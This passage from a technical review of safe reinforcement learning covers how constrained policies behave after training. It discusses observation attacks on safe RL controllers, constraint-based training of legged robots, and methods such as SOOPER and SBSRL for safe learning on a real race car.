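| Barrier with human feedback | A feasible start, known bounds on how fast scores change, a direction that leads away from all nearby limits, evaluators who follow a known model | For a large network, the bounds are unknown and nobody can check that the direction always exists |
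| CSTRL | Finitely many states and actions, a known safe policy | Visit counts are of little use when states almost never repeat |

Starting from a feasible policy is the easiest of these assumptions to meet. A language model that has already had safety training or a cautious hand-written controller for a vehicle may qualify, but a network with random weights usually does not.

The finite-state assumption is much harder to work around. A robot with continuous lidar readings is almost never in exactly the same state twice, so CSTRL's counts would stay near zero and its cost estimate would stay at the maximum. If episodes last 1,000 steps, the cost limit is 25 and the safe policy has a cost of 5, CSTRL would run the safe policy 98% of the time and learn almost nothing from the rest. Grouping similar states would make the counts useful again, but the proof would no longer apply unless all the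 states in a group behaved alike.

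## 2022 to 2026: whether policies stay safe after training

The guarantees in the previous section all concern the environment where the agent learned. A finished policy often runs under different conditions, which can raise or lower its cost.

### What changes after training

Engineers often switch off random exploration once training ends, so that the agent always takes its most likely action. This usually makes an agent safer, as it did the Q-learner on the cliff. But it can push a policy over its cost limit if the policy relies on randomness to meet that limit. In the earlier two-action example, suppose the limit is 0.6 and the policy takes the costly action 60% of the time. Without randomness, it takes that action every time and its cost rises to 1. If the limit is 0.25 and the policy takes the costly action 25% of the time, the same change lowers its cost to 0.

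*Viability of Future Actions* (2025) describes a case where switching off exploration is harmless. Its agents receive a bonus for acting randomly and a penalty for failing. If the penalty is large enough, the most likely action matches the solution of the constrained problem. The agents also learn to stay in states where many safe actions remain available, which kept them safe under stronger action noise than in training.

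The layout can also change after training, for example when obstacles are larger. If the cost counts only collisions, the agent has no reason to leave a gap. A robot that learns to pass 21 centimetres from the centre of obstacles with a radius of 20 centimetres will hit one with a radius of 25 centimetres if it takes the same route. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that when robots cannot sense an obstacle's size, meeting a cost limit at the training size guarantees no margin at larger sizes. One remedy is to vary obstacle size during training.

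Physical differences can lengthen a robot's braking distance, as a slippery floor does, or shorten it, as a rough floor does. Daneshmand and colleagues tested one kind of disturbance by adding random noise to every action of their HalfCheetah robot, including those of its recovery policy. The average number of falls rose from 164 without noise to 182 at a standard deviation of 0.05, 388 at 0.10 and 1,659 at 0.20. They retrained the robot at each noise level, so these figures measure how well the method learns under noise. A policy trained without noise might do worse if noise were added afterwards.

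Once an override is removed, the policy can fail in any situation it never learned to handle alone. Wagener and colleagues could bound this risk only under strict conditions. Hsu and colleagues did not say whether their safety buffer stayed active during testing.

### Slightly wrong observations

Sensors are never exact, and a neural network can react strongly to a small change in its input. In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) measured how observation errors affect policies that had learned to be safe. They trained PPO with a PID-controlled multiplier on six tasks with a cost limit of 5. A car, a drone and an ant each had two tasks, running between two boundaries under a speed limit and circling inside a narrow strip. They then changed each number the policy observed by at most 0.05 for the car and 0.025 for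 the drone and ant, without changing the real state of the environment.

Some of these alterations were random. Others were attacks that used the policy's own network to find the most damaging observation within the permitted range. One attack was designed to maximize cost, and another to maximize reward.

An attack can make an agent unsafe by raising its reward. The best policy within the safety limit gets the highest reward possible without breaking that limit, so any policy that gets more must break it. The attack raised the reward on four of the six tasks, where an operator who watched only the robot's performance would have seen nothing wrong.

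The table shows costs averaged over five seeds, with 50 episodes per seed. The last two columns show costs under the more damaging of the two attacks, before and after the training described below.

| Task | No noise | Random noise | Attack | Attack after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, running | 0.2 | 16.7 | 184.1 | 0.04 |
| Drone, running | 0.0 | 20.5 | 79.0 | 6.6 |
| Ant, running | 1.3 | 2.2 | 120.7 | 1.6 |
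| Car, circling | 1.3 | 29.6 | 89.2 | 2.2 |
| Drone, circling | 4.6 | 14.3 | 24.1 | 6.8 |
| Ant, circling | 4.5 | 4.9 | 80.6 | 5.7 |

All six policies met the limit without noise. Random noise alone pushed four of them over it, and the attacks pushed all six over. The random noise matters more for ordinary use, because the attacks need access to the policy and a faulty sensor's errors are not chosen to be the worst possible.

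*Adversarial training* applies an attack while the agent gathers its data, starting with tiny alterations and gradually enlarging them. The results in the table come from training against the reward-raising attack. This training removed most of the damage, but the agents earned 11% to 49% less reward when nothing was altered. The circling drone also still had a cost of 12.3 under a third attack, which makes the policy's actions differ as much as possible from its normal ones.

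Training with random noise is a less demanding defence. It brought the cost under random noise within the limit on every task except the circling drone, where the cost was 7.3. Reward fell by less than 4% on every task except the circling ant, where it fell by 25%. This seems a sensible default for designers worried about imprecise sensors, but it offers little protection against deliberate attacks, which still gave the running car a cost of 184.

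Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in FOCOPS and two off-policy methods, so it is not specific to PPO. In one of the off-policy methods, SAC with a multiplier, a larger bonus for random behaviour did not help. The benefit that *Viability of Future Actions* found under action noise therefore may not extend to wrong observations. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) considers a more realistic attacker, whose only specific information about the policy is a set of recordings of its safe behaviour.

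### Walking robots trained in simulation

Legged robots provide some of the best evidence about on-policy training with constraints on real machines. Engineers usually train them in a simulator with a reward that combines ten or more terms, many of which exist only to protect the hardware. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, replaced most of these terms with 11 constraints. Six limit how often something undesirable happens:

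- a joint leaves its permitted range of angles, speeds or torques (three constraints)
- a part of the body other than the feet touches something
- the body is too low or tilts too far
- the feet depart from the intended gait

The other five limit averages, such as how fast the feet slip and how much the body bounces and rolls.

They trained the policy with TRPO and the logarithmic barrier from IPO, which is undefined when a policy is over the limit. To get round this, they gave each constraint a temporary limit:

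temporary limit = max(d, current cost + α × d)

If the real limit d is 10 and α is 0.02, a policy with a cost of 50 gets a temporary limit of 50.2. The temporary limit falls with the cost until it reaches 10.

When the cost is above the real limit, the gap between it and the temporary limit is always α × d, so the barrier pushes the cost down with a constant strength of 1/(tαd), where t sets the barrier's steepness. As with P3O's exact penalty, this works only if the push is stronger than the pull of the reward. The test results are consistent with this explanation. Multiplying either t or α by ten makes the push ten times weaker, and in both cases unwanted body motion ended at about 0.45, over its limit of 0.35, compared with 0.32 under the standard settings.

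In simulation, six four-legged robots and one humanoid, weighing 11 to 135 kilograms, met all their limits. Kim and colleagues then ran the policies for two of the four-legged robots on hardware, over steep slopes, stairs and loose planks. They analysed about 25 minutes of sensor data from outdoor walks by one of these robots, Raibo. The table gives the average share of joints outside the permitted range.

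| Constraint | Limit | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.002 |

The real robot met all three limits by a wide margin, but the limits apply to averages, so individual violations still occurred. Raibo has 12 joints and makes 100 decisions a second, so a torque figure of 0.002 corresponds to roughly 3,600 excessive joint torques in 25 minutes.

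The other eight constraints were not checked on the hardware because the sensors could not measure them directly. They include contact between the body and the ground, which is the closest of the 11 to an accident. The constraints applied directly only to a "teacher" policy that had access to the simulated terrain and friction. The network that walked outdoors learned to imitate the teacher using only the robot's own sensors. The measurements are reassuring because the three limits still held after both the imitation and the move to hardware.

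### Constraints as terminations

Methods with a separate cost for each constraint need extra networks or extra terms in the objective. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, say this of both Kim's method and a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues, who used a modified version of P3O on a four-legged robot with wheels. Their own method, Constraints as Terminations, needs only a few extra lines in PPO. Whenever the robot violates a constraint, all its rewards from that step onwards shrink by a fraction δ, as if the episode had ended with probability δ. The robot itself carries on. For each constraint,

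δ = p × (size of the violation / largest recent violation)

and the largest δ among the constraints applies. The designer chooses p, the maximum. It is 1 for collisions and hard footfalls, and rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for most other constraints, so the robot can make mistakes while it learns to walk. Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton metres, the robot uses 3.5, and the largest recent excess was 2. With p at 0.25, δ is about 0.06, so the robot loses 6% of its future reward.

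The penalty for a violation is therefore a share of the future reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten also multiplies the penalty by ten, which avoids one of the main problems with fixed penalties. But the designer has to choose p and can no longer specify how many violations are acceptable.

The gradual scale is essential. When Chane-Sane and colleagues ended the rewards at every violation, or set p to 1 for all constraints, the robot learned nothing. They suggest this is because an untrained robot always violates some constraint and so never receives a useful signal.

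They tested the method on a small four-legged robot, Solo-12, with four seeds and ten attempts per obstacle per seed. One version rewarded the robot for following the commanded speed, while the other made this a constraint like the rest. Each cell gives the share of successful attempts, then the share of time in which at least one joint exceeded the torque limit.

| Obstacle | Speed as reward | Speed as constraint |
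|---|---|---|
| Stairs, from the front | 100%; 0.08% | 97.5%; 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5%; 0.3% | 85%; 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5%; 0.3% | 95%; 1.2% |
| Platform | 77.5%; 1.1% | 85%; 3.4% |

The first version often did not attempt to climb the stairs sideways, where the robot had a poorer view of the steps. The second usually climbed them, but exceeded the torque limit about three times as often on average. Chane-Sane and colleagues describe the torque constraint as satisfied. This is fair for the first version on three obstacles, but generous for a robot that exceeds the limit for 3.4% of a climb. Test conditions were also favourable, because external cameras tracked the robot and the system looked up the shape of the course instead of sensing it.

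Later work continues in this direction. *ECO* (2026), for example, applies energy constraints to humanoid walking.

On-policy learning suits these robots because simulation generates experience quickly. Solo-12's obstacle policy needed about 2 billion steps, which would take a real robot some 15 months of non-stop walking. With 4,096 simulated robots running in parallel, training took ten hours. Kim and colleagues say they ignore safe exploration because falls in simulation harm nobody. They focus on safety during testing, on a real robot that the simulator models imperfectly. They vary friction, motor strength, sensor noise and delays during training so that the real robot resembles one more variation.

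### Learning on the machine itself

A robot that learns in the real world cannot make mistakes so freely. Two methods from 2026 address this problem, and researchers tested both on a remote-controlled race car that makes 60 decisions a second and has to reach a goal behind some tyres. Neither relies on fresh on-policy data alone, for three reasons:

- **Quantity:** At 60 steps a second, one batch of 30,000 steps, as in the 2019 Safety Gym experiments, would take more than eight minutes of driving and allow a single update.
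- **Prediction:** As with CPO, data from the current policy can be a poor guide to a new one. To judge the new policy before running it, the agent needs a model of how the car moves and an estimate of where that model is unreliable.
- **A safe start:** Without any prior knowledge, no policy can be certified as safe, as Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out. The knowledge has to come from a simulator or from earlier recordings.

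*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that starts from a cautious policy called the *prior*. The agent keeps all its experience and uses it to train several neural networks to predict how a car will move. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come if the car takes the proposed action and then follows the prior. The estimate is higher where the networks' predictions differ. If the total reaches the limit, the prior takes over.

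Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 10, and the networks predict another 9. If their disagreement adds 4, the total is 23 and the car takes the proposed action. If it adds 8, the total is 27 and the prior takes control.

SOOPER trains the new policy on drives simulated by the networks. A simulated drive ends wherever the prior would take over, and the agent receives a cautious estimate of the return the prior would earn from that point. The agent therefore learns to keep control only where it can do better than the prior. SAILR also ends the training episode at an override, but with a fixed reward of −1.

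Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on the real car with five seeds, using a prior trained in a simulator. SOOPER roughly doubled the prior's reward and kept the average cost within the limit throughout training. The cost also stayed within the limit when they repeated the experiment with a prior trained on about ten minutes of recorded driving.

Wendl and colleagues also tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks where the physics, such as motor strength or body dimensions, differed from what the priors had trained with. It stayed within the limit on all five. It also stayed within the limit when random disturbances changed actions by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the priors had trained without disturbances. This depends on the prior being cautious enough. To make it cautious, they trained it in many variants of the simulator and added to the cost wherever the variants produced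 different next states. All these results are for the learned policy combined with the prior, so they don't show that the policy would be safe on its own.

SBSRL, the method of Vignola and colleagues, also trains several models of the car, but instead of using a takeover, it requires each new policy to meet the cost limit in every model. If five models predict costs of 4, 6, 8, 9 and 28 and the limit is 15, the average of 11 is under the limit, but SBSRL rejects the policy because of the fifth model. It also requires each drive to pass through enough situations where the models disagree, so that the car keeps learning. If the most rewarding policy already does this, the requirement has no effect.

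The hardware test started with 25,000 steps recorded using a safe but mediocre policy. SBSRL then learned over 75 episodes with each of three seeds. The cost was the energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. The car earned more reward than the initial policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit. A version that used only the average of the models' cost estimates had higher costs, which supports checking every model separately.

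The proof behind SBSRL does not cover this test, which used five neural networks to model the car. The proof applies to Gaussian processes, a type of statistical model that becomes too slow with this much data. It also requires at least 3.6 million sampled models for 95% confidence when the system has seven state variables, like the car, and the prior model's error bound is 2 in the proof's units. SOOPER's guarantee similarly assumes that the agent knows how wrong its model can be, which is hard to verify for neural networks.

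Both hardware results come from the same laboratory, use the same kind of car and task, and concern only average cost. The learning costs exclude any collisions during the earlier recordings. As Vignola and colleagues acknowledge, someone has to return the car to the start after each episode, which would be much harder with a heavy robot or a vehicle on a road.
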